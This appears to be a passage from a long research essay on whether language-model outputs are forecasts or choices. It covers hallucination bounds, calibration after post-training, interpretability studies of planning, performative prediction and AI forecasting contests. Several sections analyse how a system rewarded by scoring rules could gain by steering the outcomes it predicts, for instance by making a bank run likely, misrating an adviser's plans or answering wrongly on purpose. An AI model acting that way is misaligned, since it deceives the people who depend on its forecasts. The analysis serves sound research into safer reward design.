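$$\text{share of errors in the model's own text} \;\ge\; 2m - \frac{\text{number of valid statements}}{\text{number of possible errors}} - \delta.$$

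The fraction is tiny for birthdays, which have one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration by comparing how often statements above the threshold appear in the training text and in the model's own text. Its size equals the slope of the loss when we rescale the probabilities of those statements, so pre-training should make it small for the same reason as before. So if our sorting is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the model's own text must contain at least about 20 per cent errors.

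The bound also covers mistakes not caused by missing facts. For example, an older model that uses only the previous two words cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "completely out of". If the two are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

A model could avoid all these errors by answering a fixed list of questions and replying "I don't know" to everything else. But it would be a poor forecaster of text, because people's writing is full of claims that are not on the list. So the theorems show that good forecasters of text must assert falsehoods, not that every language model must. The earlier theorem is also limited by its definition of a fact. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a fact in that framework is anything the source documents might contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia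 lacks, even if the statement is true.

### Marking that rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach models to admit ignorance. *Why language models hallucinate* argues that the usual way of marking tests discourages this. Suppose a model's best guess at a birthday has a 30 per cent chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. However unsure the model is, admitting ignorance never earns more on average than guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines mark answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

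They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right should then answer only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad p > t.$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the birthday guess would lose 0.4 points on average and the model should decline to answer. At 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) Some national exams have used similar penalties. The paper proposes building the thresholds into the main benchmarks, because developers could easily ignore a separate hallucination test.

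Each response reveals only whether the model's confidence is above the threshold. Asking the same question with several thresholds would narrow the range. For example, a model that answers at 0.5 but declines at 0.75 acts as if its confidence is between the two.

The argument about incentives is mathematically sound, but it is less clear how much of the overconfidence in today's models the argument explains. Benchmarks affect models indirectly, by influencing the developers who choose the training rewards. The evidence for this effect is a count of benchmarks, not an experiment that changed how answers were scored and measured the effect on a model.

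### Damage or a change of task

For base models, the evidence is fairly strong that the frequencies of answers track correctness. This doesn't make them forecasts of the world in general, because the theory requires test questions that resemble the training text, where quiz questions mostly appear with correct answers. Nakkiran and colleagues expect models to behave differently on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the usual answer in print is often wrong. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at choosing true answers on TruthfulQA but improved greatly after post-training. Training that makes a model match its training text less closely can therefore make it more truthful where that text is wrong.

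The loss of calibration after post-training is harder to interpret. Training may have made the model's forecast worse. Or the model may now be giving its best single answer, in which case, as Wagner and Abend argue, its token probabilities were never meant to represent its uncertainty. Either would produce overconfident token probabilities, so more calibration charts of the same kind won't show which explanation is right.

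GPT-4's exam results did not change after reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that the training did not damage the model's knowledge. But a model could keep that knowledge and lose information about which of its answers are doubtful, so we also need to check whether that information remains.

If training had only sharpened a model's old distribution, the model would still give its doubtful answers lower probabilities than its sure ones, and flattening the distribution by raising every probability to the same power and rescaling would restore its calibration. A 2025 method called DACA does this, choosing the power that brings the post-trained model closest to its base model. No power could restore the true frequencies in the café model that a trainer had rewarded for coffee, whose probabilities were 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07, because training changed their order. DACA has a similar limit.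 *BaseCal* (2026), which also uses the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence, points out that DACA needs both models to favour the same token, which they rarely do in free-form answers.

Reinforcement learning for mathematics seems to do more than sharpen the base model's distribution. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after such training on 120 competition problems. The trained model's most likely token differed from the base model's at only about 4 per cent of positions. Using the trained model's choice at those positions and sampling from the base model everywhere else recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement. Sharpening the base model's distribution did not reliably do so. The training had changed a few decisions, as one would expect of a policy, but the study measured correct solutions, not calibration.

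*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards changes a model's output distribution but not its internal representations of its arithmetic errors. If that holds more widely, the model keeps the information, but its token probabilities no longer reflect it. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that instruction-tuned models were better calibrated when they stated their confidence than when researchers read it from token probabilities. This also supports the explanation that training changes the model's task, though many later models state poorly calibrated probabilities, which is evidence against it.

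*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a base model with a tuned model, and runs the tuned model both with and without the formatting that marks a conversation. This design could further separate the two explanations. If the tuned model became calibrated again without the formatting, it would still have its old forecast and would only be doing a different task in conversation. If it remained overconfident, the training would have changed more than how it responds in a chat.

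A more demanding test would use the base model's 50 answers to measure its uncertainty. Researchers could pick questions on which the base and post-trained models have the same most common answer, then ask the post-trained model for the probability that this answer is correct. If the stated probabilities tracked the answer's share of the base model's 50 answers, the information about uncertainty would have survived post-training. If neither the stated probabilities nor any internal signal tracked those shares, damage to that information would be the better explanation. The result could also depend on how long the training lasted, because rewarding only correct answers does nothing to preserve information about uncertainty that never changes the model's answers.

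## Whether the training objective tells us what the network is doing

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it has kept information that its answers don't show. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that people confuse how training shaped a network with how the network works when they say that a language model just predicts the next token because pre-training scores it only on the next token. They think this tells them what the model does in general, without looking inside it.

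The loss formula supports Alexander's view, because it uses nothing from the model except its probabilities. Two networks that both give tea, coffee and juice probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 get the same score, even if one has memorised the café's frequencies and the other counts the earlier entries in its context each time.

### Alexander's levels

Alexander compares people and language models at several levels.

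| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What set up the learning | Evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction | Companies that design and sell the models |
| How the learning works | The brain predicts its next sensory input and adjusts when it is wrong | The training program adjusts the network to predict the next token |
| What the learning produces | Ordinary thought, such as the steps of a sum | Probably a model of the world, used in a similar way |
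| How the machinery carries it out | Nerve cells, some of which track location with doughnut-shaped patterns | Calculations on curves in many dimensions |

Evolution shaped the brain for reproduction, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. She isn't trying to predict her teacher's next word either, even if she learned to add partly by doing so. Alexander admits the comparison with reproduction is slightly off, because evolution corresponds to the AI companies and not to next-token prediction. He uses the comparison because more people are familiar with it.

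This is a good counterexample to inferring how a network works from its training objective. It doesn't show that language models think, and one reader on Astral Codex Ten defended the post by saying it never claims they do. The comparison is weaker than Alexander suggests in two places.

First, human learning also serves action. Alexander relies on predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense. But someone who perfectly predicts a tiger's pounce and stays where she is has not learned what she needed to. A creature that cared only about accurate predictions could do very well by sitting in a dark, silent room. A base model can't make its predictions easier in this way, because it takes no actions in pre-training. Reinforcement learning makes a model's training more like human learning, since it trains the model on the consequences of what it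 writes.

Second, a language model's final layer always produces a probability for every possible next token, whatever the earlier layers do. The signals a brain sends to muscles are not a list of probabilities for its next sensations. So Alexander goes too far when he says people are predictors at every level where language models are. Still, the form of the output doesn't establish that a model's probabilities are predictions, because a policy also assigns probabilities to its actions.

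### Counting characters

At each position in a text, a network passes a long list of numbers, its activations, through a series of layers. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. Researchers can record the activations and can change them while the model is running to see how the output changes.

Alexander's main example of this research is predicting line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width, which a model has to do from tokens alone. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, does this. They averaged the model's activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation.

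Certain attention heads in effect rotate this curve to line it up with a similar curve for the width of earlier lines. They respond most when the line is nearly full, with the current count slightly below the width. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. In one passage the next word was "aluminum", which needed ten characters, including its space and full stop.

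Gurnee and colleagues tested this account in two ways. When they deleted the six dimensions, the model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break, which shows that the model needs these dimensions for line breaks and little else. When they replaced the activations for the true count, 42 characters, with the average activations for other counts, they changed whether the model predicted a line break, which shows that the dimensions carry the count. The team left open how the model works out the overall line width from the earlier lines.

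The model is still predicting the next token here, but by measuring and comparing lengths. Its method also falls short of ideal forecasting. Suppose a line of the café's log has room for a space and three more letters. "Tea" fits, but "coffee" and "juice" don't, so an ideal forecaster would give "tea" 0.5 and the line break 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues found no sign that Haiku shifts the probability of every word that doesn't fit onto the line break. If it checked only the most likely word, it would find that "tea" fits and miss the half of cases where the next word is "coffee" or "juice".

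*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the set-up with other models and reports that size alone doesn't determine how well they predict line breaks.

### Writing towards a rhyme

Rhymes test whether a model prepares for something further ahead than a line break, which is only one token away. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

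To see how, they trained a second network to imitate much of Haiku's internal computation with 30 million features, each of which tends to be active for one recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced which, then checked the result by changing the corresponding activations in Haiku itself. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the line end in "habit" much more often and changed the middle of the line, which no longer led up to a comparison. Suppressing it at other tokens had no effect.

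The team also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. This shows that Haiku can write towards an ending that researchers supply. The suppression experiment is better evidence about what Haiku does on its own, because it removed something the model was already using.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, not that they are common. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had also been through post-training, so the result can't show that next-token prediction alone produces planning.

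In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models. They calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added it at a single token near the end of a first line. The second line usually ended with the new rhyme. Separately, they gave each model second lines it had written, with the first line and the last word removed. The models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line were already leading towards it.

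*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an internal state counts as a plan only if it causes both a later word and earlier words that prepare for it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a state at "Texas" that represents Austin is a plan only if it also helps produce "is", which the model could write without knowing the capital.

Their simplest task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of the five Qwen-3 models they examined internally, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when it was right. Suppressing that model's features for the coming word made "an" less likely, and strengthening such features in models that had failed made "an" more likely. But when the Qwen models wrote couplets, even the large ones seldom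 planned far ahead.

Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* (2026) helps explain the mixed results. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. The probes worked in the larger models of all three families they tested. Then they replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63 per cent of attempts, although with only five pairs of prompts the true figure could plausibly be between 48 and 78 per cent. In every other model, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the replacement had almost no effect. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

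So a network can contain information about a coming word without using it. Maar and colleagues often changed the activations at the first line's last word, which is close to changing the word itself, so the new rhyme that follows doesn't show that the model had picked an ending in advance. The test with the missing last word is better evidence of preparation, but it doesn't show where in the network the preparation happens.

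### How a next-token loss trains for later tokens

It may seem that scoring one token at a time could never teach a network to prepare for later ones. But the training program adds up the losses at all positions, and attention heads let later positions use what the network calculated earlier. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the model's settings as it uses them at position $i$. The settings are in fact the same everywhere, so the training signal is

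$$\nabla_\theta \sum_j \ell_j = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j.$$

The terms with $j > i$ adjust the computation at position $i$ to reduce the loss at a later position $j$. For example, working out what rhymes with "grab it" hardly helps the model predict the line break that follows, but it lowers the loss at the end of the next line.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, used the term "pre-caching" for work a model learns to do at one position because it helps predict later tokens. They contrasted it with "breadcrumbs", where work done for the immediate token happens to be useful later. To separate the two, they used myopic training, in which a model can still use its earlier calculations but the loss on later tokens never adjusts them.

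On an artificial task that rewards early calculation, the loss was 0.016 with ordinary training and 0.97 with myopic training. On ordinary text, the difference was small for a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with a loss of 3.28 under ordinary training and 3.40 under myopic training. A model that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so breadcrumbs accounted for most of the benefit of context. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

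In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger difference in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 under ordinary training and 3.29 under myopic training. The importance of pre-caching therefore depends on more than model size. The myopic models learned simple grammar about as well as the others. Rofin and colleagues also found that apparent foresight can arise because every position shares the same settings, so a calculation that is useful at one position also runs at positions where it has no immediate use.

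They then examined Google's Gemma 2 and found that features that mainly affected later predictions were less useful for decoding upcoming tokens than features that served the immediate prediction. Much of what researchers can decode about a model's future output therefore probably comes from features that serve the immediate prediction. How far ahead a model computes also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models (2025)* finds that internal computation reached only a few tokens ahead on artificial grammars but considerably further when models had to find a path.

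### Forecasting somebody who plans

Pre-training never rewards a model for steering a text, but a model can still learn to write towards a rhyme, because poets do.

Suppose that, after the line about the carrot, 60 per cent of poets would end the next line with "rabbit" and 40 per cent with "habit". Half of the first group follow "His hunger was" with "like", but only 5 per cent of the second group do. The best forecast for "like" is

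$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.32.$$

Once "like" appears, the probability of "rabbit" rises to 0.30/0.32, or about 0.94. A forecaster that can calculate this for unfamiliar poems needs some representation of the possible endings and of how each one affects the words before it. As with Yudkowsky's list of primes, it has to work out something the writer had already decided. If a researcher removed "rabbit" from its calculations, its probability for "like" would fall to 0.05, and the middle of the line would change much as Haiku's did.

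Evidence of planning therefore suggests that a next-token predictor can look more than one token ahead, which is compatible with its tokens being predictions. It also fits the view that reinforcement learning turns tokens into choices, since a policy rewarded for good rhymes would need to prepare for them too. And it doesn't weaken the argument that text a model writes itself forecasts nothing, because a plan inside the network doesn't supply an independent outcome to score.

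A forecaster and a policy should treat the alternatives differently. As with the café's drinks, the log score favours giving both endings some probability, while a reward may favour writing the same one nearly every time. Haiku had features for both words, but active features aren't probabilities, and Lindsey and colleagues' example used the most likely token at each step. It would be more informative to sample many second lines and compare their endings with the ones people write. This wouldn't require looking inside the network.

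## Forecasts that change their outcomes, and rewards that pay for accuracy

A poet who has decided to end her next line with "rabbit" can correctly tell a friend how it will end. If she then writes "habit" by mistake, she will correct the line, whereas a critic who had predicted "rabbit" would have to correct his prediction.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew this distinction in *Intention* (1957) with the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the list and the detective's record both say "butter", but the basket contains margarine. The shopper has bought the wrong thing, and changing his list won't fix that. The detective's mistake is in the record, so he can fix it by changing the word. The purchases should fit the list, whereas the record should fit the purchases, a difference philosophers now call direction of fit.

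### Two kinds of optimising

Pre-training and reinforcement learning both adjust the network, but they differ in what counts as a mistake. In pre-training, the model's probabilities work like the detective's record. The text already exists, and the probabilities are wrong if they don't match it. In reinforcement learning, the reward works like the shopping list. A response that earns a low reward is wrong, and training makes responses like it rarer. Some responses also change things outside the conversation, for example when an assistant books a ferry.

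"Optimising" can mean adjusting forecasts to match the world more closely, or choosing actions that move the world towards a goal.

A rock-paper-scissors player might predict the opponent's next move and play whatever beats it. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) studies players who do this with a next-token predictor. If the opponent's moves come from a fixed random source that the predictor has learned perfectly, the player does at least as well on average as by repeating any single move. The guarantee fails against an opponent who can work out what the player will do, because the opponent's moves then depend on the prediction.

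### A forecast of a bank run

In a bank run, many depositors withdraw their money at once because they fear the bank will fail. A published forecast of a run can help to cause one. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability $p$ and depositors react, so that the actual probability of a run becomes

$$f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.$$

An accurate forecast has to satisfy $p = 0.1 + 0.8p$, and the only solution is 0.5. Now suppose the forecaster earns the simpler form of the Brier score, the squared error in the one stated probability. Her expected loss is

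$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2 \;=\; \underbrace{(p - f(p))^2}_{\text{inaccuracy}} + \underbrace{f(p)(1-f(p))}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Error | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The accurate forecast gets the worst score. Announcing 0 or 1 makes the forecast slightly less accurate, which adds 0.01 to the forecaster's penalty, but it also makes the bank's fate much easier to predict, which subtracts 0.16. Propriety assumes that a forecaster can't affect the uncertainty term.

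The log score has the same problem in a milder form. It rules out announcing 0 or 1, since either would risk an infinite loss, but the best-scoring report is still about 4 per cent (or, equally, 96). When the announced forecast is 4 per cent, the actual chance of a run is about 13 per cent.

### Stable forecasts and best-scoring ones

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they predict. The problem is older than machine learning, and a 2023 survey with the same main title begins from work that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon did in the 1950s.

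A prediction is performatively stable if no other prediction would score better on the outcomes it brings about. It is performatively optimal if it scores best when each prediction is scored on the outcomes it would itself bring about. At the bank, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal. Engineers commonly handle changing conditions by retraining on recent data, which here leads to the stable forecast. If the first forecast announced is 0.9, runs happen 82 per cent of the time. Retraining then gives a forecast of 0.82, which lowers the rate to 75.6 per cent, and further rounds move the forecast towards 0.5.

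Perdomo and colleagues worked out when retraining converges to a stable point with nearly the lowest possible loss. The bank example shows that convergence alone doesn't guarantee a low loss, since its stable forecast has the highest loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a similar example, where the usual methods settle on the point of greatest loss when the prediction's influence is fairly strong but not overwhelming. The bank's stable forecast of 0.5 is a failure if the only goal is low loss, but it is useful to a depositor who wants to know the real danger.

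*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines which scoring rules reward accuracy when a forecast can change its outcome. The paper proves that every strictly proper rule sometimes fails to do so, even in some cases where only one forecast would be accurate and its influence on the outcome is dampened. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate unless it lies at an extreme.

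The error can be small when the influence is weak. If the chance of a run were 0.18 + 0.1$p$, the accurate forecast would be 20 per cent and the best Brier score would come from announcing about 16 per cent. But Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, and the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities. (This is the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. The bank forecaster who announces 0 is 0.14 away by the same measure.)

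For questions with two outcomes, it is possible to build a scoring rule under which the best-scoring report is as close to accurate as one likes. Any such rule provably has to penalise a given error vastly more at some probabilities than at others, which is impractical. With three or more outcomes, such as tea, coffee and juice, no proper rule can keep the best-scoring report that close to accurate for every way the forecast might affect the outcome.

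Their own bank example is more alarming than the one above. A newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of the chance of a bank run, and depositors react in such a way that 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be accurate. Announcing 10 per cent would have an expected Brier loss of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain would make the actual chance 94.6 per cent and have an expected loss of only 0.054, the lowest available. A system that optimised this score would therefore make a run very likely, even though an accurate forecast of 10 per cent would have left the bank fairly safe.

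A good track record can't show that a forecaster describes events without influencing them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that shape the data, yet no efficient test can distinguish their predictions from the true outcomes.

### Which training creates the incentive

Training can reward this kind of influence only if the forecast can change the outcome and the training program credits the forecast with its score on the changed outcome. Pre-training meets neither condition, since the probability the model gives to "tea" can't change an old café log.

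Text on the internet now includes a lot of model output, which might seem to bring the influence back. Suppose four in five entries in a new café log come from a model that gives tea a probability of $p$, and one in five records a real order. Tea then makes up

$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8p = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

of the log, the same formula as for the bank. A model trained on this log still does best to match it. If the first model says 0.7, the next learns 0.66 and the one after that 0.628, so with large logs and plain sampling they drift back towards the real customers' 0.5. No model in the series gains by shading its probabilities to make its successor's text more predictable, because its own training text is already fixed. This is retraining, and it leads to the stable forecast.

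Reinforcement learning on live forecasts, by contrast, could reward a model for influencing the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a company published a model's forecasts about banks, waited for the outcomes, and rewarded the model based on the forecasts' Brier scores. Extreme forecasts would earn better scores on average, so training would make them more common. This would happen even if the model didn't understand depositors or want anything. An agent that predicts whether a program will crash and then edits the program can make its prediction come true even more directly.

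Advice can create the same incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues cite a result by Othman and Sandholm (2010) about experts who forecast how each option would turn out before somebody chooses one. Suppose one plan has a 60 per cent chance of success and another has 5 per cent, and the manager will adopt whichever the adviser rates higher. If the adviser is honest, the manager adopts the first plan and the adviser's expected Brier loss is 0.24. If the adviser says the first plan is hopeless, the manager adopts the second and the adviser's expected loss falls to about 0.05.

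One remedy is to hold the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast, as ordinary retraining does. Another is to ask the system what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Training on past events also removes the incentive to influence outcomes, because a new forecast of last year's election can't change any votes. Researchers have mostly used this method to train models to forecast real events.

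### Rewarding a stated probability

Under that kind of training, the model writes a probability because similar answers have earned rewards, so its tokens are choices, according to the argument about reinforcement learning. But the reward is highest when the probability fits the world, so those choices are rewarded only for producing an accurate record.

*Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a method of this kind. The model reads only information available before a certain date, reasons in writing and states a probability. A separate program with access to later events then scores that probability with a proper scoring rule. Ordinary likelihood training also uses proper scores, but *Future-as-Label* distinguishes its method because it trains a policy that produces whole chains of reasoning and is scored only at the end.

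Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied the idea to questions with known answers. Their model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ that the answer is correct. Let $c$ be 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The reward is

$$c - (q - c)^2.$$

The first term is the usual reward for a right answer, and the second is the Brier penalty. With the penalty alone, the model could score perfectly by choosing an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0, just as the bank forecaster profits from making events predictable.

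The combined reward prevents this. If an answer has a probability $a$ of being right and the model states it honestly, the expected reward is $a - a(1-a) = a^2$. An answer with an honestly stated 70 per cent chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer earns 0. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual probability.

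The proof fails if the log score replaces the Brier penalty. An answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, while a deliberately wrong answer would again earn 0. The model would earn more on average by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its best answer had less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack information it needed to answer.

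| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Rewarded for both | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correct answers was wrong 37 per cent of the time, and both of its losses were also 0.37, as they would be if it assigned near-certainty to every answer. Adding the penalty almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy only slightly. Asking the ordinary model to write about its uncertainty reduced the calibration error only to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

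A calibration error of 0.03 does not show that a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that was right 62.1 per cent of the time and always stated 62.1 per cent confidence would have no calibration error, and its Brier loss would be 0.235, not far above the trained model's 0.21. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the trained model stated higher confidence in the right one 69 per cent of the time. The ordinary model's token probabilities were higher for the right answer 72 per cent of the time, although they were badly calibrated.

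Training with a proper score improved calibration on six other sets of questions, but the skill carried over only in part. The calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary reward and 0.40 for the base model. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error is often still high. The model might also be quite confident in each of two answers that couldn't both be right.

### Training on events

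In Damani's experiments, a person had already settled the right answer to each question. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) instead trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions that events settled. The questions came from Polymarket, a website where people bet on things like elections and sports results. For each question, the researchers picked a date before betting closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned and then stated a probability, and its reward was the negative of the Brier loss.

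The model was shown the questions in date order, and each only once because it would have learned the outcomes by a second pass. The best version used another 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each event. The test covered 1,265 later questions.

| Forecaster | Brier loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
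| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Always forecasting 50 per cent would give a penalty of 0.25. The trained model did slightly better than o1, a leading model at the time and probably a much larger one, and the difference was statistically significant. The trained model still did much worse than the market. Several of the researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells this kind of training.

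In an early version, a common training method turned a proper score into a reward for exaggeration. The method compares several forecasts for the same question and divides each one's advantage over the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance and the group contains two forecasts, 0 and 10 per cent. After the division, the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The forecast of 0 is better nine times in ten, so the program reinforces it. Without the division, the forecast of 0 scores 0.01 better than the other nine times in ten and 0.19 worse the remaining time, so it does worse on average. With the division, 39.3 per cent of the forecasts were below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent without it.

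### How outcomes leak into tests

In a test on past events, the model may already have read about the outcome in training, and a search engine may return an article with the wrong date. Turtel and colleagues had another model check the headlines for information from the future and dropped the questions where it found any.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects questions of the form "Will this minister resign before 2030?" and keeps only those that are already settled. The answer to nearly all of these will be yes, because a no can't be final until 2030. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions whose original closing date had passed.

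*Do Your Own Research* (2026), which trains a model that can search for information, uses only questions with forecast dates after the underlying model's release. It also excludes questions with a market price below 10 or above 90 per cent, because the crowd had practically agreed on the answer.

Companies that build forecasting systems rerun past questions as often as they like and keep the changes that improve the score. Even if no outcomes leak into the system, some of its score may come from having been tuned repeatedly on those particular events. The safest test is to collect forecasts before the outcomes are known, then wait to score them.

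### Forecasting against people

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, works this way. It takes some questions from prediction markets and similar websites, and generates others, such as whether a share price will rise, from databases. Its human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests.

The entries are forecasts because each system submits a number before an event whose outcome depends on voters, oil traders or the weather, and the same formula scores people and programs. This is true whatever the system's network computes and whether or not reinforcement learning shaped it. A program that had never processed a token could enter on the same terms.

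The scale runs from 0 to 100. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, an uninformed guess scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's data, gives the score as 100 × (1 − √Brier loss), after an adjustment for question difficulty.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, and the trend pointed to parity in November 2026, with a wide margin of error. In July 2026, somewhat earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems could no longer be statistically distinguished from the superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked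 above the human median. Superforecasters still ranked first overall that month, with a score of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod Labs' *AI reaches human superforecaster range*.

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the superforecasters and current systems perform equally well. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the current systems have answered different ones, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty. The human score comes from only 57 resolved market questions and 521 database questions, yet the two sets of questions count equally. The institute says the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

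Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions favour whoever can process the most data, and that with so many entries one will eventually pass by luck. If 20 systems each had a 5 per cent chance of a lucky pass, at least one would pass 64 per cent of the time. The arithmetic is right, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

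In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, people and programs answer the same questions at the same time. An AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated he had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it.

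CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports that Mantic beat every human in the Cup. Its chief executive pointed to Colombia's presidential election, where the system gave the eventual winner about a 40 per cent chance early on and the consensus gave him about 30. That single result multiplies the odds in favour of Mantic over the consensus by only 1.33. The Cup's ranking is better evidence because it combines many questions, but the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and no question ran for longer than about four months. While the Cup was still under way, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compared such successes to "exhibition results"; its author is a forecaster who works with one of the competing companies.

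*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a stricter and closer contest, between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The best systems now seem roughly level with very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months, and this evidence does not support claims of a clear lead.

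Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that decision-makers usually want conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because nobody observes the outcome of the option the city didn't take.

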